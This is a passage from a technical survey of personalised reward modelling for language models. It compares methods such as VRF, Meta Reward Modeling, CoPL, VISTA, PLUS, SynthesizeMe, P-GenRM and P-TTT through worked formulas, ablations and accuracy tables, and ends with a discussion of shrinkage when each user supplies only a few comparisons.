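The formula doesn't guarantee that a more uncertain user gets more even weights. In this example, the user's spread adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels in the softmax. When the bases have different spreads, greater uncertainty moves weight towards the wider ones. That shift could still be useful if training gives the widest bases to components that suit most people.

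### VRF's training loss and ablations

VRF also changes the Bradley-Terry loss. For one comparison, let m be the weighted average of the component gaps and let V be their weighted variance around m. The variance-attenuated loss is

− log σ( m / √(1 + πV/8) )

Suppose a user has equal weights on two components, whose gaps are 3 and −1. Then m is 1, V is 4, and the predicted probability is 0.65. If both gaps were 1, V would be zero and the probability would be 0.73, as in the ordinary model. The formula in effect treats each weight as the probability that its component describes the user, so it also lowers the model's confidence for someone whose tastes are known to be mixed.

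Dividing m by a positive number never changes which response scores higher, so the new loss can improve preference accuracy only through its effect on training, where a mispredicted comparison has less influence if the components disagree about it.

The objective's other two terms are a separation loss, which penalises bases that are closer together than a set margin, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The KL penalty keeps users' distributions near the bases because its prior is an equal mixture of all K bases. As with FedVPA-GP's mixture prior, a user's distribution can therefore lie far from zero with only a small penalty. If it coincides with one of eight bases, the penalty before weighting is at most log 8, or 2.08.

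Lee and colleagues removed or replaced the parts of VRF one at a time. The figures are preference accuracies in per cent, averaged over seen and unseen users.

| Version | PersonalLLM, most diverse | Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 92.6 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| No separation loss | 91.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 |
| No KL penalty | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
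| Standard normal prior | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| Plain averaging of pairs | 94.9 | 62.2 | 61.1 |

On PRISM, VRF with either the new loss or the separation loss removed was less accurate than a shared reward model, which reached 60.1%. Combining an encoder with shared components is evidently not enough by itself on real preferences. The choice of prior also matters, since a standard normal prior did worse than no penalty on PersonalLLM and PRISM.

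The product of distributions, which makes the most direct use of each pair's uncertainty, added only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues didn't test a version that compares only the means of users and bases, so it is unclear whether the spread helps choose the weights. They also didn't fit the weights by optimisation on VRF's own components, which would have measured the encoder's benefit.

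VRF's accuracy was highest with eight reward components on PersonalLLM and TL;DR and with 12 on PRISM, and fell slightly with more. Its probabilities were better calibrated than a shared model's in most settings, and it adapted to new users far faster than methods that fit weights by gradient descent.

### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues keep the optimisation but learn its starting point. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), uses a weighted sum of reward components with unconstrained weights. It treats each user as a task and applies model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a model so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new task.

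In each training round, MRM copies the shared starting weights w₀ for a user and takes a gradient step on 10% of that user's comparisons:

w_user = w₀ − α × gradient of the loss at w₀

where α is the step size. It then computes the loss of the adapted weights on the other 90%. The gradient of this second loss, traced back through the first step, updates w₀ and the components. Training thus favours starting weights that predict well after adaptation, even if they predict less well before it.

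The running example of detailed and concise answers shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a single weight equals the reward gap in favour of the detailed answer, and α is 1. If the weight starts at 0.32, the best value for the pooled data, one choice of the concise answer moves it to −0.26, and the model then predicts concise answers. If the weight starts at 1, the same choice moves it to 0.27, and the model still predicts detailed answers.

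MRM's actual steps are much smaller. Cai and colleagues take one step per user with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on TL;DR. Adam's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the optimiser starts afresh for each user, two users' weights on a component can differ by only about 0.002 on PRISM after that step. Such a difference would change many predictions only if the components had very large gaps.

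Another result suggests that much of MRM's accuracy comes from what users share. With one component, a user's weight only rescales the reward, so it can't change which response scores higher unless the weight changes sign. Using two components instead of one brought only a slight improvement, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. But adapting to each user probably has some effect, since accuracy on unseen users rose as they supplied more comparisons.

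The main results compare MRM with a shared reward model and the best earlier personalised method in each column. Each figure is the average percentage accuracy over seen and unseen users, from 20 random splits.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs | TL;DR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Best earlier personalised method | 64.4 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
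| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

Cai and colleagues report that MRM improves on the best baselines by around 1.5%. This is a relative improvement for the version that uses newer embeddings from a better pretrained reward model, while most of the baselines used the older embeddings. With the older embeddings, MRM leads by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. In an ablation on unseen users, training the weights without meta-learning lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%, about the level of LoRe on PRISM.

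### Giving more weight to badly served users

In the second loss, MRM also gives more weight to users with higher losses. It multiplies each user's loss by σ((loss − threshold) / 0.5), where the threshold is the median loss in the current batch. If two users have losses of 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the first user's loss gets one and a half times the weight of the second's.

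In the main experiments a batch has only two users, so "badly served" means served worse than the other user in the batch. Larger batches helped the worst-served tenth of users up to a size of eight, but steadily lowered overall accuracy. A user's high loss may also reflect inconsistent choices rather than unusual tastes, in which case the extra weight makes the model fit noise.

Without this objective, accuracy on unseen users fell from 64.9% to 64.5% overall and from 37.9% to 37.2% for the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy. Chance can produce accuracy below 50% for this group even if the model does not have these users' tastes backwards. If each user had nine test comparisons, as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each one, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. The group may therefore contain few people who are hard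 to model.

### Passing information through a graph of users and responses

Data from the most similar earlier users can also help model a new user's preferences. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapts graph-based collaborative filtering, a technique from recommender systems. Its method, Collaborative Preference Learning, builds a graph with a node for each user and each response. A positive edge joins a user to a response they chose, and a negative edge joins them to one they rejected.

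Every node starts with a trainable vector of 512 numbers. Each of four layers then updates all the vectors, combining a node's own vector with messages from its neighbours and using separate weights for positive and negative edges. After one layer, a user's vector reflects the responses they judged, and after two it also reflects other people who judged those responses. Four layers let the vectors of two users with no response in common influence each other through a third user who shares a response with each.

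In the graph, a response's score for a user is the inner product of their two vectors. CoPL trains the graph model with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on large parameters. Because only responses in the graph have these scores, CoPL also trains a language model to score new text. This model has one shared adapter and eight specialised adapters, each a small set of added weights. The user vector determines which specialised adapter is used at each adapted layer and how strongly it is applied.

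To place an unseen user, CoPL finds the seen users who chose at least one of the same responses. It uses the graph's scores to compute how probable the new user's choices would have been for each of these neighbours. The new user's vector is then a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors, with each weight proportional to

(probability of the new user's choices)^(1/κ)

With κ = 1, this would be Bayes' rule if we assume the new user is equally likely to share any neighbour's tastes. Choi and colleagues set κ to 0.07, which raises the probabilities to about the 14th power, as if the new user had made every choice 14 times. In practice the closest few matches get nearly all the weight.

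This requires no gradient steps, but the new user has to judge responses already in the graph, and at least one seen user must have preferred the same response. A developer would therefore need a fixed survey for new users and couldn't use comparisons from their ordinary conversations.

The experiments used 10,000 simulated users of two or four types. Each user had 8 or 16 comparisons drawn from about 26,000 pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on new responses for seen users, with a language model of about two billion parameters.

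| Method | Two types, 8 comparisons | Four types, 16 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 61.8 | 56.2 |
| Encoder of Poddar and colleagues (VPL) | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| Learned vector, adapted from P-RLHF | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| CoPL | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Separate model for each true type | 64.5 | 61.5 |

Choi and colleagues built both versions from the four-type UltraFeedback-P data, which keeps pairs on which two types agree. Kim and Kim may have done the same, since their shared reward had almost the same accuracies as Choi and colleagues' shared model. With two types, the shared model was right on 74.5% of the pairs where the types agree and 49.9% of those where they differ. These figures imply that the types differ on about half of the test pairs. On those pairs, VPL was right 50.3% of the time, so its user vector helped very little, while CoPL came close to the separate models.

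The graph accounts for most of the gain with four types. When Choi and colleagues replaced its user vectors with ordinary learned ones, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, barely above the shared model. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points when they replaced the specialised adapters with a design that feeds the user vector to the language model as an extra token.

For unseen users of four types, the weighted average of neighbours reached 61.6%, compared with 59.9% for an unweighted average and 59.2% for 50 gradient steps on the user's own comparisons. This is good evidence that neighbours help when each person supplies little data. But the simulated users are unusually easy to match, because thousands of others share exactly the same tastes.

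The graph's own scores were also far more accurate than the final reward model. On unseen combinations of known users and known responses, they correctly predicted 84.8% of choices with two types and 90.0% with four. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to arise when the language model scores new text. Choi and colleagues suggest that their language models were too small to detect subtle differences between responses.

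### Refining an encoder's guess for each user

Semi-amortised inference corrects an encoder's estimate with a short optimisation for each user, as *VISTA* does. Starting from the encoder's mean μ₀, its 100 gradient steps look for the μ that minimises

loss on the user's own answers + (λ/2) × ‖μ − μ₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the running example, suppose that the encoder's estimate is 0.2, the user then picks the detailed answer five times, and the reward gap is 2.20 × μ. Without the penalty, the best μ would be infinite. With λ = 4 and the losses added up, it is about 0.69. The encoder's estimate limits what a few one-sided answers can do, while a larger number of answers can outweigh it.

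The scoring network has to work with the refined vectors rather than the encoder's raw output, so VISTA alternates between refining every user's mean while holding the network fixed and updating the network while holding the means fixed.

The refinement changes only the mean. VISTA uses the encoder's distribution, including its variance, to choose the next question, and it runs the encoder again after each answer. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, it stopped after about eight of 131 questions. A language model steered by the vector inferred from those answers gained 94% as much accuracy as it did with a full set of answers. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions, with 62.5% of the gain.

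VISTA also uses Kim and Kim's mirroring loss to guard against posterior collapse, but six of the 15 training runs in its search for good settings failed to converge, and the paper describes them as collapsed. Optimising each user's vector afterwards doesn't repair a network whose output doesn't depend on that vector.

Most of the evidence concerns survey answers, not choices between responses to the same prompt. VISTA learns which statements a person endorsed, and its scoring network computes a score from a statement's text and the user vector. With two options, this gives the Bradley-Terry model, so the method could also use pairwise comparisons. VISTA used them only on Food2D, a synthetic dataset in which simulated users choose between food suggestions based on spiciness and whether the food is vegetarian.

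The table compares accuracy on held-out answers, in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the percentage points each method lost when it used another user's vector.

| Dataset | VISTA | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D, simulated users | 62.5 (11.4) | 60.0 (9.3) | 59.1 (8.4) |
| World Values Survey | 78.9 (8.7) | 78.0 (6.6) | 75.9 (6.3) |
| PrimeX, from 18 beliefs | 63.2 (2.0) | 63.1 (2.1) | 62.5 (1.0) |

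Random choices by the simulated users cap accuracy on Food2D at 66%, so VISTA is fairly close to the limit. The losses in brackets show that the vectors contain information about particular people, which is a more direct check than plotting them. But the paper doesn't compare VISTA with and without the 100 refinement steps, so VISTA's lead over PAL and LoRe may come from the encoder or the scoring network rather than the refinement.

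### What each method keeps and gives up

Only VRF and MRM use reward factorisation in the strict sense. CoPL and VISTA also share what they learn across users, but their user vectors act through a more flexible network.

| Method | Kept from learned vectors | Kept from encoders | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRF | A weighted sum of shared components | Weights for a new user in one forward pass | Fitting to the individual, so a systematic error in the encoder remains |
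| MRM | Weights fitted to the user's own comparisons | Advance training on how to adapt to a new user | An estimate of uncertainty, and adaptation without gradient steps |
| CoPL | A trained vector for each seen user | A vector for a new user without optimisation | Freedom to learn from comparisons of responses outside the graph |
| VISTA | Optimisation on the user's own answers | A quick first estimate with a distribution around it | Single-pass speed for the final vector, and the simple fit that fixed components allow |

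## Representing users by text, examples or adapted weights instead of a vector

All the methods so far represent each user as a vector. Some researchers think this is the wrong format and would rather describe the user in words, put the user's past choices in the reward model's prompt, or adapt some of the model's weights to the user.

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) argues that compressing rich text into a vector loses information. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and adds that a language model pretrained on text may make poor use of such a vector.

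The first part is stronger against eight weights than against the 512 numbers in VPL's encoder (Poddar and colleagues). A summary of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 860 bits, while 512 numbers of 16 bits each take up 8,192 bits. The second part seems more important, because a model learns what "prefers cats" means during pretraining but has to learn the meaning of a vector's coordinates from the preference data alone.

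Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also object in *P-GenRM* that people's preferences change with the situation. For example, someone may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. But this objection applies to a fixed summary too, and a vector doesn't rule out such variation, because the reward r(x, y, z) depends on the prompt as well as the user.

### Summaries trained by reinforcement learning

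Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), by Nam and colleagues, uses two language models. A summariser with three billion parameters turns a user's past conversations into a short description of the user. A reward model, which can have as few as 0.5 billion parameters, then scores a response given that description and the prompt.

The reward model learns from the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient of this loss can't pass back to the summariser, because a summary consists of sampled words. PLUS therefore trains the summariser by reinforcement learning, with a reward that arrives when the summary is complete:

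log σ( r(x, y⁺, summary) − r(x, y⁻, summary) )

If a vague summary leaves both responses with the same score, the reward is −0.69. If the summary names the user's favourite animal and the gap between the scores rises to 2.20, the reward is −0.105. For each batch, PLUS updates the summariser with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change a model, and then updates the reward model on the new summaries.

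An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), also rewards summaries for how well they predict a user's behaviour, but it uses a frozen language model to make the predictions. With two types of user, training PLUS's summariser and reward model together gave 69.4% accuracy, compared with 59.9% with an untrained summariser and 53.5% with a fixed reward model. Summaries by GPT-4o gave 59.3%, even with a larger trained reward model.

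The table shows preference accuracy in per cent for reward models with 0.5 billion parameters. The first two columns use simulated users from UltraFeedback, and the third uses real people who were also in the training data.

| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| Distributional preference learning | 58.5 | 55.2 | 61.8 |
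| Encoder of Poddar and colleagues (VPL) | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| PLUS, untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| User's true or stated preferences in the prompt | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a model that was told the user's true criterion, so it must have identified the type nearly every time. With four types, it recovered about half of the possible gain. On PRISM, it beat distributional preference learning, which ignores who the user is, by only 1.1 percentage points. Nam and colleagues also report that PLUS and the other personalised reward models did poorly on PRISM users they hadn't seen in training.

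PLUS represents the user in text and VPL uses a vector, but the two also differ in the model that processes the user's history. PLUS uses a three-billion-parameter language model on the full text, while VPL uses a small network on fixed embeddings. Part of PLUS's advantage may therefore come from its more capable model rather than from representing users in text. Training the same large model to output a vector would separate the two explanations.

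Text has a clearer advantage when the topic changes. In a variant of Pets, Nam and colleagues trained the models on users who prefer dogs or cats, then tested them on users who prefer birds or rabbits. VPL fell to 44.8%, examples in the prompt reached 72.5% and PLUS reached 93.7%. An untrained summariser reached 85.8%, but its difference from PLUS is within the error margins, which are based on only three training runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from the language model's existing knowledge of words.

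Summaries also work with models whose weights the developer can't change. When GPT-4o was used as a judge, adding PLUS's summaries to its prompt raised its accuracy on new PRISM users from 65.9% to 72.1%. The summaries made no difference to the stronger GPT-4.1, which stayed at 74.35%. When GPT-4o wrote responses using the summaries, a reward model trained on users' survey answers scored them higher than its default responses 72% of the time. Nam and colleagues don't compare these responses with ones based on another user's summary. The published example summaries mostly describe users who want detailed and balanced answers, which many people might prefer anyway.

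PLUS can also learn from past conversations without rejected responses. Accuracy with two types was still 68.3% when the summariser read only the chosen responses. This test is easier than learning from ordinary chats, where the user may not have liked what the assistant wrote. Nam and colleagues warn that the joint training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### Personas and selected examples

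The method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* builds a prompt for each user and need not train any weights. It has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which of two responses the user preferred and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the user's other choices.
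2. The language model turns these explanations into a short persona. An automatic optimiser has already improved the instructions for this step, using other users' data.
3. With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe repeats the procedure of the first step to select the most useful past comparisons. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

The check on other choices is needed because a wrong explanation still leads to the right guess half the time. But with only five to 15 comparisons per user, the check uses very few choices.

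The main test uses PersonalRewardBench, which contains choices by about 720 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The benchmark keeps pairs on which several language-model judges disagreed. With Llama 3.1 8B, SynthesizeMe's prompts reached 61.6% accuracy on Chatbot Arena, compared with 56.7% for PAL and 54.9% for VPL. On PRISM, VPL scored highest at 58.2%, followed by SynthesizeMe at 55.2% and PAL at 54.2%. The Chatbot Arena figures have error margins of about four to six points.

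A shared reward model trained on the unfiltered data, which includes many more comparisons, beat all of them, with 68.3% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas and examples to this model raised its accuracy to 69.7% on Chatbot Arena but lowered it to 62.7% on PRISM, so they brought no clear benefit once a model had enough data from the same source.

### Criteria written for each prompt

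P-GenRM, by Zhang and colleagues, is a generative reward model, which means that it generates a written evaluation before giving a score. It uses a few of the user's past choices and the current prompt to generate a description of what the user probably wants in this situation and a list of criteria with percentage weights. It then scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion and adds up the weighted scores.

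Suppose the criteria are helpfulness, weighted 60%, and brevity, weighted 40%. A response with marks of 8 and 4 scores 6.4, and one with marks of 6 and 9 scores 7.2. This is again a weighted sum of reward components, but the model writes the components and weights in words and generates new ones for each prompt.

Training has three stages:

- P-GenRM first imitates evaluations by OpenAI's o3, which had access to the users' stated preferences as well as their choices.
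- Reinforcement learning then teaches it to evaluate responses without the stated preferences. It earns 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher and up to 0.5 for criteria that, according to a language-model judge, cover the user's stated or inferred preferences.
- The last stage adds a growing share of difficult comparisons and rewards only the correct choice.

Zhang and colleagues also sort the user descriptions into 50 clusters, each with a trained vector called a user prototype. When scoring a response, P-GenRM can write several evaluations for the user and several more based on the histories of similar users in the same cluster. It averages the scores in each set and adds the two averages. The method therefore still uses vectors, since embeddings of the descriptions determine which users count as similar.

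The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| SynthesizeMe prompt, no weight training | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Shared reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 similar-user evaluations | 75.9 | 68.1 |

P-GenRM is the only one of these text methods that clearly beats the shared reward model on both sets. Evaluations from similar users help only as a supplement to the user's own. With eight evaluations from similar users and none from the user, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7% on the two sets. Thirty-two of the user's own evaluations did nearly as well as the best mixture of the user's and similar users' evaluations.

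The results are weaker evidence about user vectors. Even if VPL ignored its user vector, it should match a shared reward model trained on the same data, yet it scored nine points lower on Chatbot Arena. The gap is probably due to less training data or a weaker implementation. P-GenRM also learned from o3's evaluations and from stated preferences, neither of which VPL uses.

P-GenRM also generates a long text for each judgement. Evaluating the Chatbot Arena test set took about 14 minutes on eight A100 processors with one evaluation per judgement and 23 minutes with 24 evaluations per judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that returns a number directly may be faster.

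### Past comparisons in the prompt

The simplest alternative is in-context learning, which puts a user's labelled comparisons in the reward model's prompt. This discards nothing in advance, and the model can use the past choices most relevant to the current prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that including past choices raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM from 52.6% to 56.2% without further training. But the model has to process the examples again for every response it scores, unless the system stores the intermediate results.

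Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained in this way learn from the user's choices. They gave each model four past comparisons and recorded which new choices it predicted correctly. Then they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of the past comparisons, leaving the texts unchanged. They kept only swaps that reversed the correct prediction, meaning that every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other response.

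On average, only 14.05% of predictions changed across three datasets and two language models. Kim and Kim's swap test is a similar test for encoders.

The models can use the examples and still score this low. On two user types, adding the examples raised Qwen's accuracy on its training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53.33%. Qwen evidently used something in the examples that helped only with the training data.

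Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user was asked. The dataset's design could allow this. The two user types disagree on every pair, so the same pair appears in training with opposite answers. The four past comparisons come from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million combinations for about 7,500 training cases. If each case keeps the same four comparisons throughout training, their questions identify the case almost uniquely. The model can then memorise the answer for each combination without using the labels. A new comparison has no memorised answer, so accuracy falls to near chance.

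This explanation also suggests a remedy: pairing each training comparison with several different sets of past choices, as Poddar and colleagues did, which makes the questions in a set a poor guide to the answer. Wang and colleagues only instructed their models to pay attention to the labels. This raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% with two user types but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% with four. They suspect an intrinsic limitation of in-context learning. However, their models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and different training examples might have changed the result.

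### Weights adapted in a single pass

Wang and colleagues' own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), stores the user's choices in the weights of the reward model. It changes one weight matrix, W, in every sixth layer of the language model. W multiplies a list of activations, k, which is the layer's representation of the text read so far. At the last token of a response, k represents the prompt and the whole response.

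For each past comparison, the method records the activations k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one. It then changes the matrix by the rule

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is a step size, set to 0.5, and v is a vector computed from the weights of the model's final scoring layer. It represents a direction associated with higher rewards. The rule is one gradient step on a simple objective, which asks W to move the output for the chosen response further along v than the output for the rejected one. Because this gradient has a closed formula, no backpropagation is needed for a new user.

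Adding up the changes from all of a user's comparisons gives

W_user = W₀ + η v sᵀ, with s = Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)

The vector v is the same for everyone, so s contains all the information about the user and is therefore a user vector. Qwen's activations have 4,864 entries in each adapted layer, so its user vectors are far longer than LoRe's list of K weights but much smaller than a separate copy of W.

In a model with one adapted layer and nothing after it except the scoring layer, the reward gap between two new responses changes by

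η × (v_r · v) × (s · Δk)

Here v_r contains the scoring layer's weights and Δk is the difference between the responses' activations. Suppose k has two entries, for detail and formality. A user earlier chose a response that scored 1 higher on detail and 0.5 lower on formality than its rival, so s is (1, −0.5). If a new response scores 0.8 higher on detail and 0.2 higher on formality than its rival, s · Δk is 0.7. With v_r · v equal to 1, the reward gap rises by 0.35. If the user had made the opposite choice, it would fall by 0.35.

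The formula is a weighted sum, with activations as shared components and s as the user's weights. In this form, P-TTT resembles both fitting and encoding. One gradient step of logistic regression from zero weights would move the weights in the same direction as s, because every choice would have a predicted probability of 0.5 and so count equally. But P-TTT computes s as a simple encoder would, by passing the comparisons through a shared network and adding up the results.

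Reversing all the labels reverses the sign of s, so this encoder can't ignore the labels. The shared weights W₀ still represent preferences that everyone has. Training the whole model with the Bradley-Terry loss on new comparisons teaches it to produce activations for which the rule works well.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, in per cent. All the users are simulated.

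| Method | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, P-TTT reached 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%, again the best result on each dataset. In the label-flip test, 77.81% of its predictions changed. Replacing its objective with one designed for predicting text lowered accuracy on two types to 50.1%, so adapting the weights isn't enough without a rule that uses the labels.

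The low scores for VPL and PLUS should be read with some caution. VPL's 50.2% is far below the 74.75% that Poddar and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-2 on two user types constructed in the same way. Wang and colleagues used the original code and tuned the settings, but if they paired each training comparison with one fixed set of past choices, VPL and PLUS could have learned the same shortcut as in-context learning.

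P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to score 32 cases and was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the examples in the prompt. It was also six to ten times as fast as fine-tuning for each user, but that baseline fine-tuned the reward model itself. Fitting a short vector on fixed components would take much less computation. It is also unclear how P-TTT behaves with more than four comparisons. Its step doesn't shrink when the model already predicts a choice correctly, so 40 similar choices would change the weights ten times as much as four.

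### The case for keeping vectors

Wang and colleagues' own results offer some support for user vectors. Meta Reward Modeling, which fits a short list of weights for each user, came second on two of the three datasets, and P-TTT itself amounts to a user vector in each adapted layer. The failures of vector methods may be due more to poor ways of computing the vector, or of feeding it to the model, than to the vector format.

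Vectors are also efficient. Li and colleagues describe their learned embeddings as a "lightweight user model", and vectors save the most computation when the reward is a weighted sum of component scores. To score 16 responses for 1,000 users, LoRe runs the language model 16 times and then combines the component scores using each user's weights. A reward model that takes a different summary as input for each user needs 16,000 runs. Feeding the vector into an early layer of the language model loses most of this saving, though the vector still takes less space in the prompt than a list of past choices.

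Some vector methods also represent uncertainty explicitly. VPL can use its distribution over the user vector to choose which comparison to ask about next, if training has made the distribution's spread meaningful. A text method could instead sample several summaries and measure how much their predictions differ. P-GenRM generates several evaluations, but it averages their scores and doesn't use their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

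### Whether users can read and correct the text

A user can read a text summary such as "prefers detailed explanations" and object to it, which is impossible with a vector of 512 unlabelled numbers. Nam and colleagues propose letting users read and edit their own summaries, but they didn't test this.

A readable description of a user can still be wrong. SynthesizeMe tested its personas for PRISM users by asking GPT-4o-mini whether each one strongly matched what the user had said they wanted from a language model. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote the personas, GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1% matched the right user and about 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen one. The personas therefore contain some information about individuals, but much of their content would fit almost anybody.

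The reward model may also rely on something other than the description. With the same Llama model on Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe reached 62.0% accuracy with the selected examples, with or without the persona. The persona alone gave 53.7%, below the 56.7% reached with no personal information. Correcting a persona would probably have little effect on such a model. Personas were more useful with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where they raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%.

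PLUS's summaries affect its predictions, but its training rewards them only for helping the reward model. The training doesn't test whether the summaries are true or whether their meaning to a person matches how the reward model uses them. One published summary contains the words "the assistant prefers clear explanations", when the preference should be the user's. Another describes a cat lover as uninterested in "human effects".

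A direct test would be to change "detailed" to "brief" in a user's summary and measure whether the reward model then favours shorter responses. If it does, users can quickly correct the model by editing the summary, whereas with a vector they usually have to make more comparisons.

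## What can be learned from a few comparisons per user

A user vector changes only when there are new comparisons, and people don't make many. PRISM users had an average of just 5.7 conversations, as Lee and colleagues note. Suppose that a developer has finished training the shared network and frozen it, so that the only unknown is one new user's vector. The error in that vector then comes from having too few choices to determine it. (How well the frozen parts suit the new user is a separate problem.)

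### Why a plain fit runs to infinity

In the simplest case, the reward has one component with a weight w. A user compares two responses whose component scores differ by 1 and picks the one with the higher score. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(w), which is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.05 at w = 3 and 0.007 at w = 5. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite, and the model predicts that this user will always pick the higher-scoring response, whether the user has made that choice once or ten times.

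This happens whenever the comparisons are separable, meaning that some weight vector gives the chosen response a higher reward every time. Doubling that vector doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss.

Small samples are very often separable. With eight components, any eight comparisons with linearly independent component gaps are separable, because eight such equations in eight unknowns always have a solution. The model would therefore fit every answer perfectly even if the user had answered at random. A counting result published by Thomas Cover in 1965 implies that random answers to 16 comparisons would still be separable half the time, if the gaps have no special alignment.

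Inconsistent users are easier to fit, because even one contrary choice among ten on the same kind of pair makes the best-fitting weight finite.

LoRe requires a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so they cannot become infinite. After a single comparison, however, its loss is lowest when all the weight is on the component that most favours the chosen response, which is as extreme as the constraint allows. Stopping the optimiser early would make the weights less extreme.

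### Shrinking the estimate

The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. With a penalty of w²/2, the fit to n identical choices minimises

− n log σ(w) + w²/2

and setting the derivative to zero gives w = n × σ(−w). The solutions grow slowly with the number of choices:

| Identical choices | Weight without a penalty | Weight with the penalty | Predicted chance of the same choice, with the penalty |
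|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 0.40 | 60% |
| 3 | Infinite | 0.88 | 71% |
| 10 | Infinite | 1.63 | 84% |
| 100 | Infinite | 3.36 | 97% |

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The penalty is equivalent to a prior in which users' weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, fits new users with a penalty of this kind.

Shrinking towards zero makes predictions more cautious, but with one component it can't improve preference accuracy. A weight of 0.40 and an infinite weight rank the responses identically, and one mistaken click still reverses the ranking. (With several components, the penalty can also change the direction of the vector, and so the ranking.)

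Shrinking a new user's weight towards that of a typical user can change the ranking even with one component. Suppose that earlier users had an average weight of 1, and that the penalty is (w − 1)²/2. The new user's first choice against the typical preference lowers the weight from 1 to 0.40, the second lowers it to exactly 0 and the third to −0.29, so it takes three contrary choices to reverse the ranking. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) gets a similar effect from its learned starting weights, because one small gradient step can't move a user's weights far from them.

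### An encoder as learned shrinkage

An encoder can learn to shrink user vectors toward the population average without an explicit penalty. If it infers an extreme vector from one choice, the reward model's predictions of the user's other choices are often badly wrong. Through training, the encoder therefore learns to adjust the vector after a single choice by about as much as the pattern of choices across the population justifies.

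The disadvantage of using an encoder is approximation error, which more labelled pairs may not remove. An encoder that never received more than eight pairs per user in training was not trained to use eighty. A penalised fit on fixed components doesn't have this limit. Each new comparison adds a term to the loss while the penalty stays the same, so the data eventually outweigh the penalty.

With few pairs, a full optimisation with a good prior should therefore do about as well as an encoder, and with many pairs it should do better. Encoders should have a clear advantage only over fits with no prior or a poor one. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, the penalised fit did about as well as the VPL encoder at five answers and better at 20, although the two methods also differ in their shared networks.

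### Accuracy with one to nine pairs

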